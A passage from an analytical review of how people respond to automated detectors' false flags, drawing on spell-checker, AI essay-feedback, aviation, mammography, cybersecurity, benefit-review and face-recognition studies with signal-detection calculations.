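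| Easy, sensitive | 13 | 9 | 0 |
| Easy, specific | 7 | 3 | 6 |
| Difficult, sensitive | 17 | 12 | 0 |
| Difficult, specific | 10 | 5 | 7 |
| All four passages | 47 | 29 | 13 |

The four passages contained 60 misspellings, of which the checker flagged 47. It raised 76 flags in total, so its precision was 62%. Participants saw nearly six times as many false flags as participants in Galletta's experiment did, which makes this study a better test of how people handle them.

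Gadala and colleagues divided the participants at the median in two ways, once by dictation ability and once by editing ability, meaning the total errors a person left in the four passages. The averages per person were:

| Group | Remaining errors (of 60) | Spoiled words |
|---|---|---|
| Better at dictation | 23.0 | 7.3 |
| Weaker at dictation | 36.4 | 7.6 |
| Better at editing | 21.7 | 6.0 |
| Weaker at editing | 38.0 | 8.7 |

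People who did better at dictation left 13 fewer errors but spoiled almost exactly as many words as the others (p = .806). Gadala's thesis, which divided people at the average dictation score instead of the median, shows even less evidence of a difference (p = .983). A randomly chosen good speller from those two groups would have spoiled fewer words than a randomly chosen weaker speller only about half the time. Gadala also found no significant difference when analysing easy and difficult passages separately (p = .871 and .935).

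Good spellers kept their advantage in correcting errors here, whereas the low scorers in Galletta's experiment caught up on flagged errors. This is probably because Word offers replacements, while the simulated checker only highlighted words, so participants had to know or guess the correct spelling. Even if weaker spellers corrected none of the 13 unflagged errors, they must have left at least 23 of the 47 flagged ones uncorrected. Better spellers must have left at least 10.

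### How many false flags people accepted

Both dictation groups spoiled about seven and a half words. Even if all of those words carried false flags, people spoiled only about a quarter of the 29 words that the checker had wrongly flagged. They left the other three-quarters correct because they rejected the flag, swapped the word for another correct one, or ran out of time before reaching it.

The true share may be even lower. The analysis counted all spoiled words, flagged or not, and Gadala lists separating the two as future work. False flags certainly caused some of the spoiling, since people spoiled more words at the setting that produced more false flags. But weak spellers might also have changed correct words that had no flag. If they did this more often than better spellers, the better spellers must have accepted more false flags than the weaker ones to reach almost the same total.

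Writers with weaker verbal skills may mistake more correct words for errors even without a checker. Gadala describes an experiment by Figueredo and Varnhagen in which students looked for errors in an essay with no false flags, and weaker spellers wrongly picked out more correct words. Galletta's team, however, found no clear difference between high and low scorers with the checker off. Gadala and colleagues had no unaided group, so we can't tell from their data how many correct words each participant would have wrongly changed alone.

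The time limit complicates the comparison further. Participants were asked to correct as many errors as they could before time ran out, so a slow reader who never reached the last paragraph could not spoil any words in it. If weaker spellers worked more slowly, they met fewer false flags, and their 7.6 spoiled words came from fewer opportunities, which would hide a real benefit of ability.

### Why the better editors spoiled fewer words

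The results for editing ability differ from those for dictation ability. People who left fewer total errors also spoiled fewer words (6.0 against 8.7), and the corresponding difference in the thesis was significant (p = .012).

Grouping people by their total errors is a problem because the total includes the spoiled words. If two people each leave 30 misspellings in the passages, and one spoils 4 correct words while the other spoils 12, their totals are 34 and 42. With the dividing line at 37, the first person joins the better group because she spoiled fewer words. The groups will then differ in how many words they spoiled, even if the differences between people came entirely from luck.

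The published averages allow a rough estimate of how large this effect could be. The standard deviation between people was about 4 for spoiled words, judging from the dictation comparison, and about 12 for total errors. If spoiled words were unrelated to remaining errors, they would account for about one-ninth of the variance in the totals, because (4/12)² = 1/9. They would then also account for about one-ninth of the 19-error gap between the better and weaker editors, which is about two words. Because the published figures are rounded, the estimate could be anywhere from one to four. The observed difference in spoiled words was 2.7, so most or all of it could come from the way the groups were formed.

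Gadala and colleagues point out that editing ability, unlike dictation ability, includes recognising false flags. They are right that the two measures capture different things, although they are closely related (r = 0.77). A dictation doesn't test whether someone notices errors while reading, or stays calm when a checker highlights a correct word. But to show that good editors are better at rejecting false flags, the researchers needed to identify the good editors from separate evidence. They could have grouped people by their errors on two of the passages and compared the groups' spoiled words on the other two.

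Dictation is a poor test of homophones, because a listener who hears *there* or *their* without a sentence around it cannot tell which is meant. But only 6 of the 29 false flags fell on homophones, so this is unlikely to explain why better spellers showed no advantage. A more likely reason is that 21 of the other 23 fell on words of the two harder types, where even a good speller may be unsure. Gadala's results fit this explanation, because in the easy passages only the seven best spellers did not spoil more words when the checker produced more false flags.

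### Does equal damage mean equal discrimination?

The difference of 0.3 spoiled words is tiny, but the estimate is imprecise because the study had only 47 people. The published test implies a standard error of about 1.2 words, so the 95% confidence interval runs from about two more spoiled words for better spellers to nearly three fewer. Three fewer would be a reduction of more than a third, about as large as the difference Gadala found between good and poor editors. The experiment therefore makes a very large benefit of spelling ability unlikely but does not rule out a useful one.

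The researchers recruited enough people to detect an effect as large as the one Galletta's team had found between working with and without a checker. They did not choose the sample size to detect a benefit from verbal ability.

Better spellers also made more changes. Counting only changes that turned a wrong word right or a right word wrong, they made about 44 each, and 16% of these introduced an error. Weaker spellers made about 31 each, and 24% introduced an error. A better speller's change was therefore more likely to improve the text, even though both groups introduced almost the same number of errors per person.

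In signal-detection terms, accepting more true flags and the same number of false ones means a higher d′. We can calculate d′ if we assume that every spoiled word had carried a false flag and that every accepted true flag led to a successful correction. The number of flagged errors that people corrected is not published, but it can be bounded because they could have corrected at most 13 unflagged errors.

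| | Better spellers | Weaker spellers |
|---|---|---|
| Misspellings corrected (of 60) | 37.0 | 23.6 |
| Flagged misspellings corrected (of 47) | 24.0 to 37.0 | 10.6 to 23.6 |
| Falsely flagged words spoiled, at most (of 29) | 7.3 | 7.6 |
| d′ under these assumptions | 0.7 to 1.5 | −0.1 to 0.6 |

On these assumptions, better spellers would be better at telling true flags from false ones, even though they rejected no more of the false flags than weaker spellers did. They would also be more willing to accept flags in general, which would offset this advantage when a flag was false.

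But the assumption about corrections is doubtful, and it matters most for weaker spellers. A failed repair counts as a remaining error in these figures, which lowers the speller's apparent d′. If weaker spellers often failed to repair errors, they may have recognised true flags nearly as well as better spellers did, and the groups could have differed only in knowing what to type.

Finding out whether verbal ability helps writers reject false flags would require going back to the records and counting how many true and false flags led each person to make any change. The current results show only that better spellers produce better texts with a checker, and that they do so by correcting more errors rather than by making fewer correct words wrong.

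### Writers working in a second language

People writing in a second language are an obvious group to check for an effect of verbal ability, because they are often unsure of words and rules and many depend on automated corrections. Gadala's experiment included 21 people whose first language was not English. They tended to do worse at dictation, but dictation scores did not predict spoiled words, so there is no sign that they spoiled many more than native speakers did. The published analysis does not compare the two groups directly.

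In *How Well Does AI-Generated Feedback Work?*, Coyne, Galvan-Sosa and colleagues (2026) gave 1,899 learners of English comments on their essays in a university course that produced more than 20,000 drafts. Each comment highlighted an error, explained what was wrong and told the student what to do. The students then had to edit the essay themselves, much as Gadala's participants did, and could like or dislike any comment.

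Four experienced English teachers rated a sample of the comments. They judged between 92% and 98% of the underlying corrections to be valid, depending on the system that wrote the comment, so a small share of the comments were false flags. The students' likes and dislikes had no statistically significant relationship with either the teachers' ratings of the comments or their judgements of whether the corrections were valid. On a five-point scale, the teachers gave an average of 4.12 to comments that students had liked and 3.83 to comments they had disliked.

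This is only weak evidence that learners cannot recognise false flags. Students reacted to only about 3% of the comments they viewed, and 92% of the reactions were likes. The sample that could be compared with the teachers' ratings had 295 comments, and only about ten of them contained an invalid correction. A like or dislike also doesn't show whether the student changed the text. Students who explained a dislike complained that the comment was wrong or highlighted the wrong words, so at least some students were checking the comments.

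The study cannot show whether stronger learners judge the comments better, because nine in ten of the students were at the same intermediate level. Half of the students never opened the feedback, so they never had to judge the comments.

In *From Use to Oversight*, Rismani, Blodgett and colleagues (2026) asked 48 people who used English daily at work or in their studies to write a cover letter with an AI assistant that suggested the next sentence. The researchers planted spelling or grammatical errors in some of the suggestions, which makes it easier to see what people accept. Accepting one of these suggestions adds an error to the text, as accepting a false flag does, but the writer has to find a fault in the suggestion rather than recognize that her own word is correct.

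Before they started, half of the participants watched a video on how to use the assistant, while the others watched one that also explained how it works. Those who saw the fuller video understood the system better, but their letters contained more grammatical errors, and they tended to accept more of the flawed suggestions. In an earlier pilot with eight people, flawed suggestions instead made up 11% of those accepted after the fuller video and 22% after the simpler one, so the effect may be less stable than the main result suggests.

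Dey, Gnesdilow and colleagues point out in *Potential Pitfalls of False Positives* that students may not even understand that automated essay evaluators make mistakes, whereas Gadala's participants had been warned of errors.

In *L2 students' barriers in engaging with form and content-focused AI-generated feedback*, 45 second-language computer science students asked ChatGPT to comment on their argumentative essays, then argued against 22% of the feedback and ignored another 16%. These figures do not show how much of the rejected feedback was wrong, so they are not enough to distinguish good judgement from general distrust.

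## How false alarms cancel gains in detection

A more sensitive setting flags more real errors but also more correct words. If the extra flags lead a writer to fix two more errors and to make two correct words wrong, her text has as many errors as before. The outcome depends on how many flags of each kind the setting adds and how strongly each kind influences her edits.

### The break-even point

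Suppose a more sensitive setting adds *T* true flags and *F* false flags. Let *g* be how much a flag raises the chance that the user repairs a real error, and *s* how much a flag raises the chance that she spoils a correct item. Both are relative to what she would have done with the same item unflagged, so a flag on *comittee* adds nothing to *g* if she would have corrected the word anyway.

On average, the extra true flags remove *T* × *g* remaining errors and the extra false flags add *F* × *s* spoiled items, so

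change in total errors = *Fs* − *Tg*.

The sensitive setting reduces errors only if *Tg* is larger than *Fs*, which means that

*g*/*s* > *F*/*T*.

To show how much the text matters, the table compares the 1,000-word report from the first section, which has 10 misspellings, with the worse one, which has 100. In both cases, the user's *g* is 0.5 and *s* is 0.1.

| Moving from the specific to the sensitive setting | 10 misspellings | 100 misspellings |
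|---|---|---|
| True flags added | 3 | 30 |
| False flags added | 18 | 16 |
| *g*/*s* needed to break even | 6 | 0.5 |
| Extra errors repaired | 1.5 | 15 |
| Extra words spoiled | 1.8 | 1.6 |
| Change in total errors | +0.3 | −13.4 |

This user responds five times as strongly to true flags as to false ones. That ratio is more than high enough for the sensitive setting to help her in the bad text, but slightly too low in the good text, where the setting leaves her worse off.

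The two kinds of error may not matter equally. If a remaining error is *k* times as bad as a spoiled item, the setting is worthwhile when *g*/*s* exceeds *F*/(*kT*). When *k* is 2, the break-even ratio for the good text falls from 6 to 3, and the sensitive setting becomes the better choice. Designers who follow the fail-safe approach in effect set *k* so high that spoiled items hardly count.

Gadala quotes a formula by Swets for the best alerting threshold, which has the same form as the rule for β* in the first section. The formula treats the detector as if it decided alone. When a user makes the decision, the threshold should also depend on how she responds to flags. A designer should lower it until the expected damage from one more flag equals the expected repair, which happens when the evidence for an error is β* × *s*/*g*. If users reject most false flags, *s*/*g* is small, and the threshold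 can be lower than it should be for a detector that decides alone. This assumes that *g* and *s* stay the same as the threshold moves. In practice, the added false flags may be harder to reject, because they fall on items that are also hard for the detector to classify.

Flags can also do more harm than good on average. In a mammography study by Alberdi and colleagues, which Gadala describes, a false prompt raised by 12.3% the probability that readers marked the area as malignant. This outweighed the effect of true prompts on recognizing real cancers, so *s* seems to have been larger than *g*.

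### Six more true flags and six more false ones

In the spell-checker experiment by Gadala and colleagues, the sensitive setting added six true and six false flags in each easy passage, and seven of each in each difficult one. The checker therefore made the same number of mistakes at both settings, *F*/*T* was 1, and the break-even point was *g* = *s*. This ratio favors the sensitive setting, because in a text with few errors the added false flags would usually outnumber the true ones.

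The two kinds of flag mostly fell on different kinds of word:

| Flags added by the sensitive setting | Easy passage | Difficult passage |
|---|---|---|
| True, on homophones | 5 | 5 |
| True, on other words | 1 | 2 |
| False, on homophones | 1 | 1 |
| False, on other words | 5 | 6 |

Participants finished an easy passage with an average of 7.47 total errors at the specific setting and 6.79 at the sensitive one. In difficult passages, the averages were 12.0 and 11.6. Dividing each drop in errors by the number of true flags added, which equals the number of false flags added, gives *g* − *s*. This is about 0.11 for easy passages (0.68/6) and 0.06 for difficult ones (0.4/7). In an easy passage, the sensitive setting therefore removed a net of about one error for every nine pairs of true and false flags it added.

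These estimates assume that participants responded the same way to everything else, including unflagged words and the flags that appeared at both settings. If the extra false flags made participants warier or took up their time, the estimates include those effects too.

A small difference between *g* and *s* could mean that people largely ignored the added flags, or that they acted on both kinds. The tests in Gadala's thesis point to the second. Participants corrected more errors at the sensitive setting and also spoiled more words, and the p-values show what happened to the total:

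| Difference between the two settings | Easy passages | Difficult passages |
|---|---|---|
| Errors corrected | p = .001 | p = .05 |
| Words spoiled | p = .032 | p = .003 |
| Total errors | p = .064 | p = .668 |

In the difficult passages, the setting clearly changed what people did but had no detectable effect on how many errors they left behind.

The thesis's graphs also set upper limits on *g* and *s*. No ability group averaged more than about 1.6 spoiled words in an easy passage, so six extra false flags cannot have added more than that. This means *s* was at most 0.27 and *g* at most about 0.38, so most of the added true flags in easy passages did not lead to a repair the user would otherwise have missed.

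### Who gained from the sensitive setting

Gadala expected that on easy text, better spellers would gain more from the added true flags than they lost to the false ones, while weaker spellers would lose more than they gained. On difficult text, the better spellers would be unsure of more words, and they too would do better at the specific setting.

The difference between settings was clearest among the 22 better editors, defined as those who left fewer total errors. On easy passages, they made 30% fewer errors at the sensitive setting than at the specific one (p = .002). The weaker editors did slightly better on these passages at the specific setting. On difficult passages, the weaker editors did better at the sensitive setting, and the setting made almost no difference to the better editors.

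The 30% gives a rough estimate of *g* − *s* for each half of the participants. If the better editors' errors were spread over the four passages in the same proportions as everyone's, they made about 1.6 fewer errors in an easy passage at the sensitive setting, so their *g* − *s* was about 0.27. The other 25 people must then have had a *g* − *s* of about −0.03 to produce the overall average. By this estimate, the sensitive setting helped the better editors considerably and had almost no effect on the others.

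Some of this contrast may come from how the groups were formed. A person who happened to do well on the easy passage with the sensitive setting got a better editing score and also appeared to benefit from that setting. Good luck on the other easy passage made the setting look less helpful, but scores varied less there (a standard deviation of 2.58 against 3.13), so the two effects would not have cancelled completely. Dictation scores avoid this problem because they come from a separate task.

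The thesis and the later paper by Gadala and colleagues analysed the same 47 people differently. The thesis divided them into two groups at the average score, while the paper used each person's exact score. These are the p-values for total errors, scored by the final word:

| Did the effect of the setting depend on... | Thesis | 2021 paper |
|---|---|---|
| dictation ability, in easy passages? | .301 | .098 |
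| editing ability, in easy passages? | .004 | .040 |
| dictation ability, in difficult passages? | .355 | .308 |
| editing ability, in difficult passages? | .859 | .536 |
| dictation ability and difficulty together? | no joint test | .037 |
| editing ability and difficulty together? | no joint test | .052 |

The evidence that ability alone determines the better setting is weak. The paper reports eight tests of this claim, four of them under the Correct Detection rule, and only the one for editing ability in easy passages was significant. If no real effects existed, at least one of eight independent tests would still reach p < .05 about a third of the time.

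There is stronger evidence that the right setting depends on the combination of ability and difficulty. Both tests of this under Correct Detection were significant (p = .038 and .013), including one that used dictation scores to measure ability. Gadala and colleagues call this strong evidence, but that overstates it because the four tests overlap heavily. The two ability measures correlate closely, and so do the two scoring rules. The thesis, which compared the settings separately for each group and difficulty, did not find a significant reversal.

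The directions of the differences also only partly matched the predictions. When spellers were grouped by dictation, the better ones made fewer errors at the sensitive setting on easy text and at the specific setting on difficult text, as Gadala expected. Contrary to the prediction, weaker spellers did better at the sensitive setting on difficult text. Only the five weakest spellers did better at the specific setting on easy text.

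Those five even corrected fewer misspellings in the easy passages when the checker flagged more of them. The thesis suggests that they could not correct difficult homophones such as *discretely* and *discreetly*, even when the checker flagged them. That would explain a *g* of zero, but not a negative *g*. The extra flags may have taken time away from errors they could have corrected, or the result may be due to chance because the group was so small.

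Gadala and colleagues suggest that some words in the difficult passages were too hard even for the better editors, whether or not the checker flagged them correctly. More true flags then failed to help, while more false ones still did harm. In the formula, difficult words lower *g* and may raise *s*, which would remove the better editors' advantage.

### Did accepted false flags hide a larger effect?

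Gadala's thesis found no significant overall difference in total errors between the settings, and Gadala suggests that the better spellers' response to false flags is one reason. For the sensitive setting to help better spellers as predicted, they had to gain more from its additional true flags and also reject most of its additional false ones. They corrected more errors than weaker spellers but changed about as many correct words to incorrect ones, so they lost part of the expected benefit.

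The loss could have been large. Suppose a better speller has a *g* of 0.4. In an easy passage, the sensitive setting removes 2.1 errors if she rejects nearly all the added false flags (*s* = 0.05), but only 0.9 if her *s* is 0.25. An experiment with 47 people could easily detect the first effect and miss the second.

However, this can only be part of the explanation. The thesis also tested whether the sensitive setting increased corrections more for better spellers than for weaker ones, and found no evidence of this in either easy passages (p = .737) or difficult ones (p = .775). Better spellers made more corrections at both settings. The results therefore supported neither half of the prediction.

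Gadala also estimates that detecting a medium-sized effect would have required about 125 participants. Gadala chose which words to flag by imagining how users would react, and proposes using the measured reactions to choose settings for a future experiment. That would make a difference between users easier to find, but it would not show how often such differences occur with ordinary detectors.

### When users stop heeding alarms

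In the spell-checker experiment, people acted on the false flags. Users who see many false flags can instead ignore the detector, as the owners of the oversensitive smoke alarm did. Researchers call this the cry-wolf effect.

Sorkin and Woods (1985), in *Systems with Human Monitors*, analysed workplaces such as flight decks and power-plant control rooms, where a person and an automated system both monitor a process and the system alerts the person. Wickens and Colcombe (2007), in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting Associated With a Cockpit Display*, summarised that work as showing that the person and the system together may do better than the person alone only when the false-alarm rate is relatively low.

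The break-even formula does not capture this effect because it assumes that new flags don't change how users respond to the old ones. On an easy passage from the spell-checker experiment, the specific setting gives 7 true and 3 false flags, and the sensitive setting gives 13 true and 9 false. If *g* is 0.5 and *s* is 0.2, the flags remove a net 2.9 errors at the specific setting (3.5 − 0.6) and 4.7 at the sensitive one (6.5 − 1.8). But if the extra false flags make the user 38% less likely to act on any flag, the sensitive setting removes a net 2.9 errors, the same as the specific one.

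A user who starts ignoring flags should spoil fewer words per false flag and leave more errors uncorrected. Participants in the spell-checker experiment corrected more errors and spoiled more words at the sensitive setting, so widespread ignoring of flags does not explain their results. But their sessions lasted only about an hour, and 59% of the flags at that setting were true. People who work for months with a less precise detector have more reason to ignore its flags.

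Wickens and Colcombe found that a more sensitive alarm can help even when it raises more false alarms. Student pilots used a joystick to keep a cursor on a target while watching a traffic display for aircraft that would come within three miles. A new aircraft appeared every 10 seconds, and about half were on a conflicting course. In the first experiment, the alarm made 10 misses and 10 false alarms among 80 aircraft. In the second, with 12 different pilots, it made 4 misses and 16 false alarms. It flagged six more conflicts and raised six more false alarms, the same tradeoff as in the easy passages.

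The pilots' d′ for detecting conflicts rose from 1.89 to 3.38, and they tracked the target more accurately. The false alarms slowed their responses by about a second in some conditions, which could have helped, because a conflict becomes easier to judge as the aircraft gets closer. The second alarm was slightly better at telling conflicts from safe passes, but Wickens and Colcombe doubt that this explains the size of the improvement, which they regard as partly unexplained.

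The evidence that the pilots heeded the alarm less is also mixed. Wickens and Colcombe conclude that compliance fell, but with an ordinary two-state alarm, response times suggested that pilots complied more in the second experiment, where about 70% of alarms were true. The researchers warn against extending the result to systems that detect very rare events, where precision may be well below 50% and the cry-wolf effect could be much stronger.

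False alarms can also make users miss more errors in places the detector has not marked. Gadala describes a study by Zheng and colleagues in which radiologists read the same mammograms with different rates of prompts. When false prompts rose from 0.5 to 2 per image, the radiologists missed more abnormalities in areas without prompts. The false prompts may have left them less time or attention for the rest of the image. Alberdi and colleagues suggest that such misses could also occur because readers rely more on the absence of a prompt when most prompts are false.

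Studies differ on how many false alarms users will tolerate. In a study of colon scans that Gadala cites, radiologists did not wrongly report more healthy patients as abnormal, even with as many as 25 false marks in one set of images. Another study found that radiologists rated a mammography program more favourably as it gave more prompts, but the study had only four readers and too few cancers to measure how often they missed one.

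People also underuse detectors for reasons other than too many false alarms. *Benchmarking Automation-Aided Signal Detection* notes that users tend to disregard imperfect aids even when the advice might help. Earlier research summarised in *Identifying Inefficient Strategies in Automation-Aided Signal Detection* (2022) suggests that users shift their decision threshold in the direction of the aid's verdict, but not far enough.

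Users can underuse an aid by agreeing with it only as often as it is right. In an example from Wiegmann and colleagues that Gadala repeats, an aid is right 80% of the time and the user agrees with it 80% of the time. If she has no other information and disagrees at random, she is right in 68% of cases (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2), compared with 80% if she always agreed. A user who sometimes overrules the detector out of caution, without evidence about the individual flag, mostly discards good advice.

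### When reviewers discard true alerts

Even a reviewer who hasn't tired of false alarms can lower detection by mistaking some true alerts for false ones. *Toward Responsible AI-Augmented Cyber Defense* (Aljumaily, Abed and Alseelawi, 2026) simulates this in a system that protects computer networks. Three detectors watch for attacks, and the system acts on every alert unless a human analyst reviews and rejects it.

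Before any review, the simulated system detects 98.4% of attacks and raises a false alarm on 14.3% of harmless events. The analyst accepts 90% of the true alerts she sees and 5% of the false ones, a d′ of about 2.9. If she reviews a share *r* of the alerts, then

final detection rate = 0.984 × (0.90*r* + 1 − *r*)

final false-alarm rate = 0.143 × (0.05*r* + 1 − *r*).

When the analyst reviewed 12% of the alerts, the final false-alarm rate was 0.126 and the detection rate was 0.971. When she reviewed all of them, the false-alarm rate fell to 0.007, but the detection rate also fell, to 0.885. Detection fell because the analyst, though very good at telling true alerts from false ones, discarded a tenth of the attacks that reached her.

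Review still reduces total errors greatly. The simulation assumes that 2% of events are attacks, so 10,000 events include 200 attacks and 9,800 harmless events:

| Alerts reviewed | Missed attacks | False alarms acted on | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12% | 6 | 1,235 | 1,241 |
| 100% | 23 | 69 | 92 |

Full review adds about 17 missed attacks and prevents about 1,170 false alarms, so it does more harm than good only if a missed attack is at least 68 times as harmful as a false alarm. That is possible in network security, where a single break-in can be disastrous, but if the two kinds of error count equally, full review is much better.

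Detection falls because of how the simulation is designed. The analyst can reject alerts but cannot find attacks that the detectors missed, so any mistake she makes on a true alert must lower detection. Aljumaily and colleagues conclude that the best amount of review lies somewhere between none and all. Their equations do not support this for fixed costs, because the detection and false alarm rates both change linearly with the share of alerts reviewed. Total cost is therefore lowest when the analyst reviews either everything or nothing, depending on the cost of a missed attack. For partial review to be best, the model would need another assumption, for example that analysts become less accurate as their workload grows.

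The simulation also treats every unreviewed alert as a successful response to an attack, and Aljumaily and colleagues acknowledge that human review would look better if automatic responses sometimes failed. It selects alerts for review at random, although reviewing them in order of score would generally give better results. The accuracy figures are illustrative, so the simulation shows how the loss can occur but not how large it is in real security teams.

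### When false flags cost only time

In *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI*, Chohlas-Wood (2026) simulated a detector for mistakes in food benefits paid under the US Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program. An AI system flags possible discrepancies in a household's file, such as wages that do not match a pay slip, and an experienced reviewer checks each flag before the state issues the benefits. Combining the flags with a statistical model that ranks cases by risk brought 26 of 27 jurisdictions below the error rate at which they would have to share benefit costs. Review based on risk scores alone cost about seven times as much in the median jurisdiction where both methods reached that target.

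In this simulation, reviewers dismiss every false flag, so *s* in the break-even formula is zero. They correct 80% of the real errors that the system flags and leave the rest unchanged. Each flag takes five minutes to check, whether it is true or false. At the simulation's labour cost of $30 an hour to the state, a false flag therefore costs $2.50.

A false flag can still do indirect harm when the state combines the two methods. Reviewers search unflagged cases for errors that the AI missed, but in flagged cases they check only the flags. A false flag on one part of a file can therefore keep them from finding a real error elsewhere in it. Chohlas-Wood also warns that incorrect flags could delay benefits or lead to burdensome document requests, but the simulation does not measure these harms.

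Allowing reviewers to make new mistakes would matter little at the 80% precision that Chohlas-Wood assumes. Of 100 flags, 80 are true, and reviewers correct 64 of those errors. If they wrongly changed one in ten of the 20 correct items, they would add only two errors. But the simulation keeps precision at 80% even in the tests that vary its other assumptions. If only 20 of the 100 flags were true, reviewers would correct 16 of those errors, and they would introduce 16 new ones if they wrongly changed one in five of the 80 correct items.

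## Which false alarms are hardest to recognise

False flags are hardest to recognise when they fall on correct items that closely resemble real errors. A writer will immediately dismiss a spell checker's flag on her own surname, but a flag on a correctly used *affect* is harder to dismiss if *effect* would look just as natural in the sentence. Users also accept more false flags when a larger share of the flags are false, even if they judge each flag equally well. Skilled users are especially likely to see mostly false flags, because they leave fewer real errors for the detector to find.

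### False flags that resemble real errors

A detector's false flags are the correct items it scores as most likely to be errors. Raising the alerting threshold removes the lowest-scoring false flags first. If the detector and the user rely on similar cues, those that remain will be fewer but harder for the user to reject.

In face recognition, a false alarm is a false match between photographs of two strangers. Edakoth and colleagues tested whether people find false matches harder to spot when the software uses a stricter threshold. They used photographs of about 2,000 people, which gave nearly nine million pairs of strangers. For each of four commercial algorithms, they found the thresholds at which it wrongly matched one pair in 1,000, one in 10,000, one in 100,000 and one in a million.

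Three ranges of similarity scores lie between these thresholds. After removing twins, the researchers took from each range the three pairs of strangers that the algorithm scored as most alike. Each of the 801 untrained reviewers saw the nine pairs from one algorithm, mixed with three pairs that showed the same person. Reviewers rated each pair on a seven-point scale, and the researchers counted "not sure" as a judgement that the people were different.

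| Range of thresholds | False matches that reviewers accepted | d′ |
|---|---|---|
| Loosest (1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000) | 8.5% | 1.81 |
| Middle (1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000) | about 10% | 1.70 |
| Strictest (1 in 100,000 to 1 in a million) | 21% | 1.24 |

Reviewers recognised only 67% of the genuine matches, so they leaned towards answering "different people" throughout. Their reported criterion fell from 0.46 in the loosest range to 0.18 in the strictest. The researchers used the same genuine matches to calculate the figures for every range, so the rise in accepted false matches by itself lowers both d′ and the criterion. The researchers interpret the fall in the criterion as a weaker bias towards "different", but reviewers could hardly have changed their criterion from one range to another, because the pairs came in random order and reviewers did not know which range a pair belonged to.

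The share of false matches that reviewers caught fell from 91.5% to 79%, while the share they wrongly accepted more than doubled. The paper's discussion also exaggerates the decline in detection by stating that it fell by more than half.

A stricter threshold still leaves far fewer false matches after review, even though reviewers catch a smaller share of them. In 10 million comparisons between strangers, a threshold of one in 1,000 produces 10,000 false matches, and a threshold of one in 100,000 produces 100. If reviewers accept 8.5% of the 10,000 and 21% of the 100, about 850 false matches remain after review at the looser threshold and 21 at the stricter one.

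The four algorithms were similarly accurate, but reviewers caught some algorithms' errors more easily than others'. In the strictest range, reviewers had a d′ of 1.44 on one algorithm's pairs and 1.06 on another's. The published figures imply that they accepted about 17% of the first algorithm's false matches and 29% of the other's. Edakoth and colleagues suggest that algorithms may differ in how far they use the same facial features as people. An algorithm that relies on the same features would make errors that also look right to a person. However, each algorithm's result in this range comes from only three pairs of strangers, so the difference may be due more to those faces than to the algorithms.

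Reviewers never saw the algorithm's verdict or were told how accurate it was, so the decline in the strictest range comes from the difficulty of the pairs, not from deference to the algorithm. At work, reviewers usually know that the software has declared a match, which could make them accept more false ones. The photographs are also likely to be of lower quality, and larger databases contain more strangers who look alike.

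The pairs were hard even compared with those in tests designed for people. Edakoth and colleagues compare their results with an updated version of the Glasgow Face Matching Test, whose makers selected pairs with the help of an algorithm, experts and novices. People's discrimination on that test is between 1.64 and 1.75, well above the 1.24 for pairs in the strictest range.

Some detectors produce less convincing false alarms. In *Effects of machine learning errors on human decision-making*, participants looked for targets with help from a model that drew boxes around what it had detected. They identified the model's false alarms more easily than the targets it missed. A box shows the user where to look, so a false alarm is easy to reject if nothing inside the box resembles a target.

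### When the innocent explanation is hard to see

How closely a false alarm resembles a real one also depends on what the user knows. *Cry Wolf* (Roden and Layman, 2020) describes a set of 73 computer-security alarms modelled on real ones at a university. Each alarm reports that someone has logged in to the same account from two cities, too quickly to have travelled between them. Thirty deserved investigation. The other 43 had innocent explanations, such as the use of a VPN, a service that can make a user appear to be in another country.

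Fifty-one people, most of them students, each judged 50 of these alarms. They had a written guide with typical travel times and advice on what else might explain the logins. On average they judged about three-quarters of the alarms correctly, but in one group only 16% of people were right about the hardest alarm.

Two of the most troublesome false alarms involved barely possible trips between European cities. Roden and Layman think people probably escalated these to be safe. Four others, which caused trouble in only one of the two groups, came from mobile phones. A phone abroad may first connect through its home country, so its owner can appear to be in two places at once. One alarm showed logins from Miami and London 54 minutes apart. This looks like a stolen password unless the participant notices that the Miami login came through a mobile network and knows why that matters. The guide explained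 this near the end, and Roden and Layman suspect that some participants did not read or remember it.

High scorers had at most a moderate advantage over low scorers on these alarms. Low scorers did better on at least one of them, although each group had only seven people. These alarms resemble the difficult words in the spell-checker study, where good spellers spoiled as many words as weaker ones. General ability helps little if the user lacks the one fact that shows the alarm is false.

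### When most flags are false

The same alarms appear in Layman and Roden (2023), *A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate*. Participants acted as junior analysts and decided whether to escalate each of 50 alarms to a senior colleague. Half of the alarms were false for 25 participants, and 86% (43 alarms) were false for the other 26. Participants did not know how many alarms were false and received no feedback on their decisions. Escalating a false alarm wastes the colleague's time, but it does not damage anything correct, as accepting a false flag in a text does.

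In the group with more false alarms, a median of 33% of escalated alarms were real, compared with 80% in the other group. The difference is 47 percentage points, or a relative fall of 59%, although the paper describes it as 47% lower precision. The group with more false alarms also took about 40% longer. The two groups did not differ significantly in the share of real alarms they escalated.

The precision of people's decisions would have fallen even if they had recognised false alarms as well as before, because precision, like a detector's, depends on how common real problems are. For example, an analyst might escalate 78% of real alarms and 28% of false ones. When half of the alarms are real, 74% of those she escalates are real. When only 14% are real and she escalates each kind at the same rate as before, the figure drops to 31%.

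Layman and Roden do not report how often participants rejected false alarms, but their other averages make it possible to work this out:

| Average per participant | 50% false alarms | 86% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Real alarms escalated | 19.5 of 25 (78%) | 4.8 of 7 (69%) |
| False alarms escalated | 7.0 of 25 (28%) | 9.8 of 43 (23%) |
| Share of escalated alarms that were real | 74% | 33% |
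| Total errors | 12.5 | 12.0 |
| Approximate d′ | 1.4 | 1.2 |

The people who faced more false alarms escalated more of them in total, but a slightly smaller share. Both groups made about the same number of wrong decisions and were similarly good at telling true alarms from false ones. Nearly all of the drop in precision therefore comes from the mix of true and false alarms they faced.

In Roden's (2019) master's thesis, *An Empirical Study of Factors Impacting Cyber Security Analyst Performance*, participants correctly dismissed 68% of false alarms in the group with fewer false alarms and 74% in the group with more. The thesis is almost certainly an earlier analysis of the same experiment, since the group sizes and average times match, so it is not independent confirmation. But it too shows no loss in the ability to reject false alarms.

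The thesis labelled some alarms differently and counted 96% of the alarms shown to the second group as false. By those labels, this group detected 98% of real alarms and the other group detected 84%. Roden suggested that seeing many false alarms had taught the second group what normal activity looks like. But each person in that group saw only two alarms that the thesis counted as real, and Roden had designed one of them to be obvious. The group's advantage disappears under the later labels, which count seven alarms as real.

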